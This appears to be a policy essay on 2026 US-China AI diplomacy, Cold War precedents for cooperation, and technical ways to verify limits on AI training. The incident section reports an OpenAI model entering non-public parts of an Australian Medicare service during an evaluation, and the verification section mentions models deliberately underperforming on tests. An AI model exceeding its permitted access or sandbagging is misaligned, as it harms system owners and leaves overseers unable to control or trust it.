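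By July the governments were planning to discuss AI in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. If Chinese officials shared that view, they did not expect relief from those controls in return for talking.

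The first exchange took place shortly before Xi's visit, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating the incident channel, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A drawback of holding AI talks during trade consultations is that officials who bargain over tariffs are well placed to trade safety for economic concessions, a kind of bargain Sheehan wants Washington to refuse.

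Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then announced the dialogue and the channel in separate documents, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording in the table comes from ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

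| | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

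China seems to have accepted the dialogue without adopting the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing's text uses "AI" throughout. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the leaders' November meeting uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" only when summarising Trump's remarks.

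The difference is probably harmless while relations are good. But researchers normally use the word only for something nobody claims to have built, so a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident with an ordinary model could argue that the American text did not cover it.

Both governments also kept their earlier positions. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether Beijing was giving up its broad, multilateral approach for Washington's narrower focus on safety and warnings. The ministry's spokesman answered that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance, Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reported.

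Beijing listed the AI dialogue seventh of eight outcomes. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two militaries also promised a memorandum on crisis communication, which could prove useful for AI because news of an accident with a military system might first reach the other side through the armed forces.

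### What would happen after an accident

The incident channel is the year's most practical result, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, or what either government should do after an alert.

An accident in June 2026 shows why each of these matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

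If the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, OpenAI would first have had to notice and tell Washington, because the channel connects governments and the accident happened inside a company. If that had taken three months, Beijing would have heard three months late, even if Washington had passed on the news immediately. China requires its developers to report some incidents to the state, so the Chinese government might hear of an accident at home more quickly.

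An American official would then have to decide whether the breach was serious enough to report. With no agreed threshold, the official would be tempted to wait for more facts, or to keep quiet if the Chinese had not noticed the breach. Reporting it would mean admitting to a rival that an American company had lost control of a model and that the model could break into a government network.

Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the alert. A model that breaks into a network by accident leaves much the same traces as a deliberate attack, and a government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He warns that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake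 a technical failure for an attack. A bare message would do little to prevent this, so the sender would probably have to include details the receiver could check, such as the times and addresses of the intrusion, and perhaps offer to help stop it.

Some people in China have been asking for rules of this kind. On 2 October Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"). According to the article, the two sides would have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report. They should first agree, it argues, on what makes a risk "major" or a loss of control serious. People on the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that both countries planned to discuss specifics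 in November.

The demand for consequences goes further than anything in the September texts, and it is hard to see what the penalty would be. The obvious one, to stop sending alerts in return, would leave both countries worse informed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting more modestly, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thinks distrust could hinder even that.

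### The November round

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokeswoman referred him to the department in charge, according to Beijing Daily. On 10 November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said each side had heard the other's perspective in talks "at a technical level". He had nothing to announce and called the matter "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

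Bessent gave more detail on the same day, telling an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. This is close to Sheehan's idea of AI safety in parallel. But EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject, so both may have been on only the American agenda.

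A week later the governments had still not announced a date. On 24 November Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, and a caption beside his article described the exchange as due that month. Neither Xinhua's accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met quietly. Washington might also count the technical talks that Rubio described, since its text specified only an exchange "by" November. If nothing more happened, the dialogue could lapse as the Geneva talks did, which also began with one meeting and a general willingness to continue.

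### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, and called it very important. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words. He described the agreement in two ways, and they are some distance apart:

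- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first would cover a drone that picks its own target, a program that assigns aircraft to missions, and perhaps software that decides which supplies to send to the front. The second would cover only the start of something large, which commanders would hardly leave to a machine anyway. "Involved" is also open to interpretation. An officer who approves a list of two hundred targets in ten minutes is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

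In Beijing's account, published by Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version, but it doesn't mention military decisions, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's own position rather than a joint one. The longer Chinese-language report includes the same sentence and doesn't mention military use either.

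Neither government appears to have published a text of the understanding. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the meeting that neither had explained how it would work. Xi may well have said what Bessent reported, since China had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier. But for now the understanding rests on one participant's description of a private conversation, so a Chinese commander accused of breaking it could reply that his government had never announced it.

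### The competition of the same months

The rivalry intensified during these talks. American export controls restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers, AsiaOne reported.

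Bessent told CNBC that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's most advanced. He said Chinese customers had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, permission to buy the H200 is not worth much to Beijing as a concession, and the United States has less to offer in any bargain over chips.

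The two countries are also in dispute over distillation, a way of copying a model through its outputs. A developer sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, without needing access to the original's weights. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this. The company being copied has trouble stopping it because the questions can look like those of an ordinary heavy user, and the copier can spread them over many accounts. Intellectual property had been near the top of the planned agenda for September, but it is not among the eight outcomes that Beijing published.

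Washington was also organising its allies, and a few days before Shenzhen it signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked whether this would affect the leaders' meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026), but did not threaten to cancel anything. After the trip, Bessent argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he linked to cyberattacks, was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

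### Separate tracks or costless promises

A hopeful reading is that the two governments have learned to keep cooperation and competition separate. Xiao had hoped that neither would impose new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington imposed some three days before this one, but Xi still met Trump, and Xinhua reported that both sides found the talks positive and constructive and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In Washington in September, Xi had acknowledged that the two countries compete in AI but argued that they have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Anyone who holds this view would expect the first agreements to be small.

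A sceptic would reply that the agreements have survived because neither country had to give anything up. None of them obliges either country to delay a model, reveal a secret or admit an inspector. Two governments in a prisoner's dilemma, both determined to race, could have signed every one of them. A government also has little reason to walk out of talks that require no concessions, so the survival of the talks after the new chip restrictions is weak evidence that cooperation and competition run on separate tracks.

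The sceptical reading better describes what the two countries have agreed so far. The hopeful reading is mostly a forecast of what the agreements will become, and it may still prove right. For example, a promise to report accidents requires nothing of a country until it has an accident, but then the country has to disclose it.

The best evidence would therefore be an alert in which one government warned the other about a failure of its own model before anyone else had discovered it. That government would be accepting embarrassment, and perhaps exposing a weakness, for the sake of the arrangement. A warning about a criminal group or a third country's model would be useful but would prove less, because the sender would have nothing to hide. On the military side, a Chinese statement that matched Bessent's would help, but it would be stronger evidence if either army changed a weapon or a procedure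 to comply.

Outsiders may never hear of an alert, since both governments would have reasons to keep it secret. They can more easily see whether the dialogue acquires named officials, a written threshold for reporting and a fixed calendar. Those steps also take little effort, but governments seldom bother with them for a channel they don't intend to use. If Washington tightens the chip controls again and the next session goes ahead on schedule with technical staff present, the two tracks are probably separate. If Beijing postpones the session or asks for chips in exchange for holding it, they were never separate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

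## Does cooperation in low-risk fields spread to dangerous ones?

The US-China agreements of 2026 require so little of either country that their value depends mostly on whether they lead to further cooperation. AIxGEO similarly predicts that joint work in its five fields will build trust for harder subjects. Scholars use the term "spillover" for the spread of cooperation from one field to another, usually from an easier one to a harder one. The idea dates from the 1940s, and relations between Washington and Moscow since then provide several test cases.

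### Functionalism and its successor

The Romanian-born political scientist David Mitrany developed an early version of this idea, which he called functionalism. In *A Working Peace System* (1943), he proposed building international bodies around practical needs instead of ideology. One of his models was the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that managed a river basin crossing several states. He thought that enough such bodies would "make frontiers meaningless". *From the Private to the Public and Back Again* (Rosenboim, 2013) shows that Mitrany expected public bodies to adopt methods of cooperation that had worked in companies, and later to regulate those companies. Mitrany was a political adviser to the multinational Unilever from 1943 to 1960.

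Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, explained in more detail how cooperation might spread. He studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours had pooled control of two industries. His theory, neofunctionalism, assumes that people pursue their own interests, but that their view of those interests changes as they benefit from working together. In *Neofunctionalism*, Niemann and Schmitter (2009) distinguish three ways cooperation can spread. The last column of the table suggests what each might look like in AI.

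| Route | How cooperation spreads | European example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | A joint project creates problems that only wider cooperation can solve | Coal and steel needed a common transport policy | A shared medical model needs common rules on data security |
| Political | Officials and interest groups that benefit press for more | Thousands of national officials worked together on European committees | Hospitals and companies lobby for wider exchanges |
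| Cultivated | The staff of a joint institution promote its growth | The European Commission arranged package deals between governments | A joint secretariat proposes new projects |

Early events supported Haas, as cooperation on coal and steel led within a few years to a common market and an atomic energy community. He predicted a European political community before the end of the market's twelve-year transition. Instead, in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began a boycott that paralysed the Community, and by the mid-1970s Haas had called his own theory obsolete. The theory regained support when European integration sped up again in the 1980s. But Niemann and Schmitter, who are sympathetic to it, accept that it presumes developed, diversified economies and democratic governments. China is not a democracy, and it shares no institution with the United States that has powers like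 the European Commission's.

Coal and steel were also high-risk, and the French government chose them largely because they were the raw materials of war. The best-known success of spillover therefore began in strategic industries, among countries on the same side in the Cold War, which makes it a poor precedent for farming projects between rivals.

### The artichoke's heart

In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) argued that cooperation does not spill over into areas where vital interests are at stake. Governments will bargain over "low politics", such as trade and welfare, because a gain on one matter can offset a loss on another. They won't accept such an exchange in "high politics", meaning defence and foreign policy. If a government values shared flood forecasts at 5 and its military lead at 100, the forecasts are a poor reason to risk the lead. Hoffmann would go further and deny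 that a government compares the two on a single scale at all.

Supporters of integration hoped to take sovereignty from governments gradually, like eating an artichoke leaf by leaf. Hoffmann replied that "even an artichoke has a heart", and that governments grow more watchful as they see their sovereignty shrink. Successful cooperation could therefore strengthen resistance to the next step. He also thought that discord over vital interests could damage cooperation on lesser ones.

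The failure of a European defence treaty supports Hoffmann's view. The six members of the coal and steel pool signed the treaty in 1952 to create a joint army, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954, and the six turned to trade instead. Many European states have since given up their national currencies, so states may guard fewer powers than Hoffmann supposed. But he was describing friendly neighbours, and rivals have more reason to guard whatever they consider vital.

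### Smallpox

The smallpox campaign should be a good case for spillover, because the same virus concerned both doctors and weapon makers. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate the disease. Manela recounts in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Washington showed little interest because it was backing a malaria campaign in which the Soviets had no part. For several years the smallpox programme had an annual budget of only $100,000 to $200,000. The United States began supporting the programme in 1965, when the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries.

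A properly funded campaign to eradicate smallpox began in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year, and succeeded in 1977. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly two billion doses of vaccine. The campaign cost $98 million in total. The United States contributed $25 million directly and was the largest donor to the WHO, which also helped pay. An American, Donald Henderson, ran the programme, and laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta divided the advanced analysis of samples. Henderson resolved quality problems with the Soviet vaccine privately to avoid embarrassing his partners.

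The work continued through wars in Nigeria, Bangladesh and the Horn of Africa, while the superpowers backed opposite sides in Vietnam. Manela attributes this partly to political leaders paying the programme little attention once they had approved it, which left room for mid-level experts who agreed on what good science looked like. It also helped that both governments could credit the WHO, a neutral body, since neither wanted to credit the other.

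Henderson's *From Russia without love* describes a secret Soviet programme to mass-produce smallpox and load it into missiles while the eradication campaign was under way. Eradication would have made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating once the disease was gone. Sandakhchiev recalls in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each side suspected the other of misusing smallpox research, even as the laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta worked together.

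Soviet records of a 1971 smallpox outbreak stayed secret for decades, although eradicating a disease depends on finding every case. Ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The first had just returned from an expedition on the Aral Sea, according to CNS's *Jonathan Tucker*. The American researcher Alan Zelicoff later argued that a weapons test had probably caused the outbreak, but Henderson called his report alarmist, according to Herald-Standard's *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia*.

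Ten years of joint work against the virus therefore did not visibly restrain the people turning it into a weapon. This is probably partly because political leaders mostly ignored the programme, which let its officials cooperate undisturbed but left them with no influence over the leaders' decisions about weapons.

Even the remaining stocks of smallpox virus proved hard to give up. In 1990 a WHO committee recommended destroying all known stocks by the end of 1993, but this was postponed. Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* attributes the postponement to scientists' protests and delays in sequencing the virus. It also gives a later count of 451 samples in the American repository and 691 in the Russian one.

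Politics seems to have shaped health cooperation more than the reverse. Zhdanov's visit reflected the new Soviet policy of "peaceful coexistence", and CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* describes the campaign as a practical application of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers. An earlier case also gives little sign that joint medical work calms a rivalry. Between 1956 and 1959, the American Albert Sabin and the Soviet virologist Mikhail Chumakov developed an oral polio vaccine and tested it on 10 million Soviet children, according to *Vaccine Diplomacy*. Three years later, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, though nobody can measure whether relations would have been worse without the vaccine.

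### Spacecraft, warships and the hotline

Four other arrangements range from a civilian prestige project to the control of nuclear crises.

| Arrangement | What the two sides shared | What they kept back | How it fared in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct text link between Washington and Moscow | Their own secret coding methods | Leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 |
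| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Rules and signals for ships and aircraft, with yearly reviews | The movements of submerged submarines | It lasted through the 1973 war and the renewed tension of the early 1980s |
| Apollo-Soyuz, 1975 | A docking system, flight plans and training visits | Most rocket technology | Plans for further joint flights lapsed as relations worsened |
| International Space Station, built from 1998 | One station with connected American and Russian sections | Technology covered by export controls | Joint crews kept flying after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 |

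The US-Soviet agreements signed around the time Apollo-Soyuz was approved, on both easy and hard subjects, followed from a decision that leaders in both countries had already made to improve relations. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leaders signed agreements on health and the environment on the 23rd, space on the 24th, incidents at sea on the 25th and nuclear arms on the 26th. This sequence isn't evidence that cooperation spread quickly from one field to the next, because negotiations on nuclear arms had begun in 1969. When détente broke down, Washington let the space agreement expire in 1982.

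Apollo-Soyuz did contribute technology to later space cooperation. A descendant of its docking mechanism connected an American shuttle to the Russian station Mir in 1995, twenty years after the flight.

Cooperation on the International Space Station came closer to affecting weapons. In 1993 the United States invited Russia to join, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from working on other countries' missiles, and Russia agreed to limit a sale of rocket-engine technology to India. This improved security, but it came from a negotiated trade in which a place in the space programme was part of Russia's reward, not from habits of cooperation formed in space.

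The International Space Station has survived because leaving would be difficult for both Russia and the United States. The Russian section provides much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American section provides much of its electricity. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most of its contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station. Yet two decades of cooperation on the station did not stop Russia from destroying one of its own satellites in a weapons test in November 2021, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter.

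The United States and China haven't begun such a partnership in space. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, so two rivals can be kept from cooperating in a field that looks safe for another pair.

The hotline and the naval agreement did lead to further cooperation, but both addressed military dangers from the start. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, and the governments set up the hotline the following year. In 1971 they agreed to improve it with satellites and, on the same day, promised to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents.

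The naval agreement followed collisions and dangerous manoeuvres between warships. It prohibited crews from simulating attacks, for example by aiming guns at the other side's ships. In 1973 the two governments extended this protection to merchant ships, and in 1989 they agreed to related precautions for their armed forces as a whole. These agreements did not end the naval rivalry. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

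This is an example of the functional route working between two closely related problems. Officers who had rules for warships could see that merchant ships needed them too, and could reuse much of what they had already agreed.

### Treaties that did not hold

Cooperation that begins with a dangerous subject can also fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined, but neither the treaty nor years of joint work against smallpox stopped it from expanding its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials learned much more about the programme in 1992, when Kanatjan Alibekov, one of its senior officials, defected.

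Two other treaties worked for a long time before they collapsed. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that China, which had never signed, could build such weapons. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020, complaining of Russian limits on flights, and Russia left the next year.

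Joint crews lived on the space station throughout these withdrawals. Good relations in space did not keep the treaties in force, and the station stayed open after they ended.

### "High" and "low" AGI

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, expects a similar separation in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or beyond human level in many fields. Max calls commercial systems that serve the public "low AGI" and secret systems that states build for defence and intelligence "high AGI". Max predicts "fragmented coexistence", in which technical cooperation on low AGI could last indefinitely alongside an arms race in high AGI, with neither having much effect on the other.

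The explanation comes from construal-level theory, a psychological account of how distance affects thinking. Engineers who solve problems with foreign colleagues come to know them as particular people. Leaders are more distant from a rival and judge it by a general image of an enemy, which the engineers' good experiences hardly change. Hostility can still spread from leaders to engineers, but usually because leaders decide to impose measures such as sanctions.

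Max makes a conceptual argument by classifying systems and drawing analogies, does not measure whether any AI project changed relations between states, and calls for research to test the prediction. The main analogy is to relations between the European Union and Russia. Tom Casier's 2020 study found that their energy trade and academic exchange had continued through six years of crisis, which Max calls a "stable equilibrium". In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine and cut most of its pipeline gas to the EU, and the EU banned most Russian oil and coal. Max's theory allows for deliberate breaks like these, so it gives little idea of how long cooperation in the safer fields will last.

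The smallpox campaign and the space station fit Max's prediction quite well, but the naval agreement is harder to explain. Max holds that rival strategic programmes lack the conditions for any meaningful regime, yet two hostile navies kept a useful agreement for decades. Psychological distance may help explain this too, since the crews met at close range and knew exactly which manoeuvres frightened them. If so, direct contact matters more than whether a field is civilian or military. Teams building secret AI for rival governments would have almost no direct contact.

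Max also argues that technical knowledge passes easily from commercial to military work but trust does not, which is a more useful distinction for judging AI proposals. A joint AI project could therefore leak capabilities to a rival's military without making either government feel safer.

### How far AI resembles these cases

In the older cases, governments could often share a technology without helping a rival build weapons. Smallpox vaccine contained a different, milder virus, so it was no use to someone making a weapon, and a spacecraft docking mechanism does not improve a warhead. This is harder with AI, because a model that reads medical scans and one that picks out targets can use the same chips and many of the same methods. A neofunctionalist might welcome this overlap, because it would put pressure on governments to agree about security as well as medicine. But a government can also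 respond by ending the medical project. The American chip controls of October 2022, which Max discusses, show how quickly a commercial product can become a security matter.

Private companies hold much of the knowledge about AI, so an American official can't promise to share a company's latest safety test the way Soviet officials could promise vaccine, which their state made. The company may also worry more about another American firm than about China. Firms that profit from foreign ties have a reason to defend them, which Mitrany would have seen as an opportunity. But the rivalry between the United States and China worsened even though decades of growing trade had given thousands of firms an interest in good relations.

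AI also changes faster than the subjects of the earlier agreements. The smallpox virus changed little in the nineteen years between Zhdanov's proposal and the end of the disease. Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* contrasts the clear milestones of the space race with AI's continuous progress, which has no agreed end and affects every part of the economy. AI may never offer a pause like the one that followed the moon race. A subject that is safe to share when a project starts may become sensitive before the partners have learned to trust each other.

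Of these differences, only the close connection between civilian and military uses might make spillover more likely than it was in the Cold War, and it could just as easily stop cooperation as extend it. The cases best support the idea that cooperation spreads between neighbouring problems, among people who already deal with them and have authority to act. On that evidence, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 could lead to a common scale for rating the severity of accidents, and later to warnings about near misses. A joint project on flood forecasts is more likely to lead to one on droughts than to either of these.

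## Can rivals check each other without giving away secrets?

The Biological Weapons Convention failed without inspections, while the INF Treaty had them and worked for many years. A limit on frontier AI would need inspections too, and much of the disagreement about co-opetition comes from different views on whether they are possible.

Plan A can recommend a binding limit because the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find nearly all the world's AI chips. Sheehan thinks binding agreements are out of reach for now and prefers measures that each country would take anyway, which need little checking. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on spies and the threat of sabotage first and on inspections later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares states that cannot verify a deal to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model,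 hidden progress can likewise undermine restraint.

Better inspections would not persuade everyone to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States can keep its lead through chip controls and very strong security around its models. An American official who believes it can has little reason to sign even a perfectly verifiable treaty.

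### What an inspector might take home

An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector with free access to an AI model could copy the file containing its weights and leave with the product of a very expensive training run. The training methods are also valuable, and some data centres will do secret work for armies and intelligence agencies. Lighter inspections protect these secrets but make cheating easier to hide. Harack and colleagues call this the "transparency-security tradeoff". The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced their study, describes the ideal as a scheme that shows a rival is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe.

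Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

1. The country's declared AI work happened as it described.
2. That work follows the agreed rules.
3. Its declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centres.

A careful cheat will lie about whichever claim inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors would expose a lie about the first three claims 90 percent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 40 percent of the time, the chance of catching the cheat is about 40 percent. Adding an independent method with a 30 percent chance of finding the same data centre would raise this to 58 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent layers of checks.

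### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors would start with the chips, because physical objects are harder to hide than data or algorithms. Each country would register its advanced chips, and inspectors would follow random samples of them from the factory to their destruction. This tracking is the main defence against hidden data centres. It would reveal where a country's computing power is, which is sensitive but much less so than a model. The United States and the Soviet Union disclosed similar information when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

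Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose a country registers a million chips and secretly moves 20,000 of them, or 2 percent, to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 150 chips at random and ask to see them, they have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. This works only if the country can't bring the chips back in time or show a substitute with a copied serial number.

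It also works only for registered chips. A country could use smuggled chips, older chips whose locations were never recorded, or chips made in a secret factory. Satellites can help find a large data centre, but they might miss one that is underwater or inside an ordinary-looking building. A country could also spread its training over many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will become practical.

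Physical inspection is the technical check closest to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes live video tours, in which an auditor directs someone through a data centre, as relatively established, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to each customer as more novel. Those audits matter because a chip's location does not show who is using it.

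### Watching the chips work

A power meter can show whether a known data centre is doing more than its owner declared. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity and time the declared work should take, then compare these estimates with the readings. Hidden work might show up as unexplained power use, or make the declared work seem to take longer than estimated.

Power readings reveal little about a model, though they may show whether a data centre is training models or running finished ones. But estimates based on these readings are imprecise, and a cheat could hide work within the margin of error or exaggerate how much computing the declared work needs. Keeping the margin small might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them. Baker and colleagues also list the modelling behind the estimates as an unsolved problem.

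Inspectors could learn more from the data that chips exchange. Devices called network taps would record random samples of it, but the most thorough version requires redesigning hardware close to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which avoids needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could compare the recordings with a declaration, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

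The chips could also keep signed records of their work. This would give the clearest view of all if the chips were secure, but in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the security features in existing chips proved inadequate, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Checking training records

Inspectors could check how a developer made a model by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick a stretch between two copies at random, rerun the training from the first copy, and see whether the result roughly matches the second. A developer that had secretly used different data or a different method would probably fail this check.

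The records contain almost everything a rival would want to steal, so inspectors can't take them away. A developer might also forge records of training that never took place. Researchers have designed tests for such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues say more are needed. Even accurate records cover only the training that the developer declared.

### A facility both sides trust

The most promising answer to the secrecy problem is a small, closely guarded data centre for running the checks. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results. The side under inspection controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and supervises everyone who leaves, which assures it that its secrets stay inside. The computers run the agreed tests on the models and records brought in, and only a short result comes out. A thousand "pass" or "fail" answers take up 125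 bytes, while a large model's weights take up hundreds of billions of bytes.

Even one such answer can be sensitive, since a rival that learns a model failed a test for dangerous biology skills also learns that the model has them. The two sides would also have to decide who sees the tests. A developer that knows the tests can prepare its model to pass, but one that doesn't may fear that they are designed to extract secrets. Limiting the size of the result helps ease that fear. AI auditors could investigate more freely than a fixed test allows, since the two sides could erase the auditors' memory afterwards, but both sides would have to trust them.

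A country could cheat by submitting a harmless model and using another, so the facility has to be combined with checks on training records and chip use. A model might also deliberately perform badly. Britain's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. The pilot shows the basic idea can work between willing partners, but a hostile government would attack the system much harder. Baker and colleagues' list of remaining tasks includes building a facility that both sides can secure.

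### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large violations need people to carry them out, and some of those people may talk. Inspectors could interview employees, meet them regularly in private and reward anyone who reports a violation. These methods can uncover any kind of cheating, including attempts to defeat the technical checks. In interviews, inspectors would ask only a narrow list of agreed questions, to keep employees from giving away unrelated secrets.

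OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, independently of the rest, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. A government planning a violation would therefore use a small, loyal group and watch its members closely, and fear of punishment could make all of them less likely to report it.

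Governments could start these programmes soon because they need no new technology, but AI may make them less useful, since a secret project that needs fewer programmers has fewer potential whistleblowers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

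### Checking a limit on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will spend more than 2 million chip-days on training any one model. A chip-day is one standard chip working for a day. One country has a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, which can do 10 million chip-days in 100 days. The country declares where the centre is, how many chips it has and how the chips were used. These numbers are illustrative.

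| Declared use | Chip-days | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Training one new model | 2.0 million | Rerun random stretches in the shared facility |
| Running finished models | 6.5 million | Rerun a sample of the answers with the declared models |
| Small experiments | 1.0 million | Rerun a few and check that they do not add up to one large model |
| Idle | 0.5 million | Check that power use was low |

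Inspectors would also locate a sample of the country's registered chips and interview some of the staff. If the country had spent 4 million chip-days on the new model but falsely reported half of them as time spent running finished models, it would need thousands of false answers that a rerun would reproduce, and the power readings might still not match its report.

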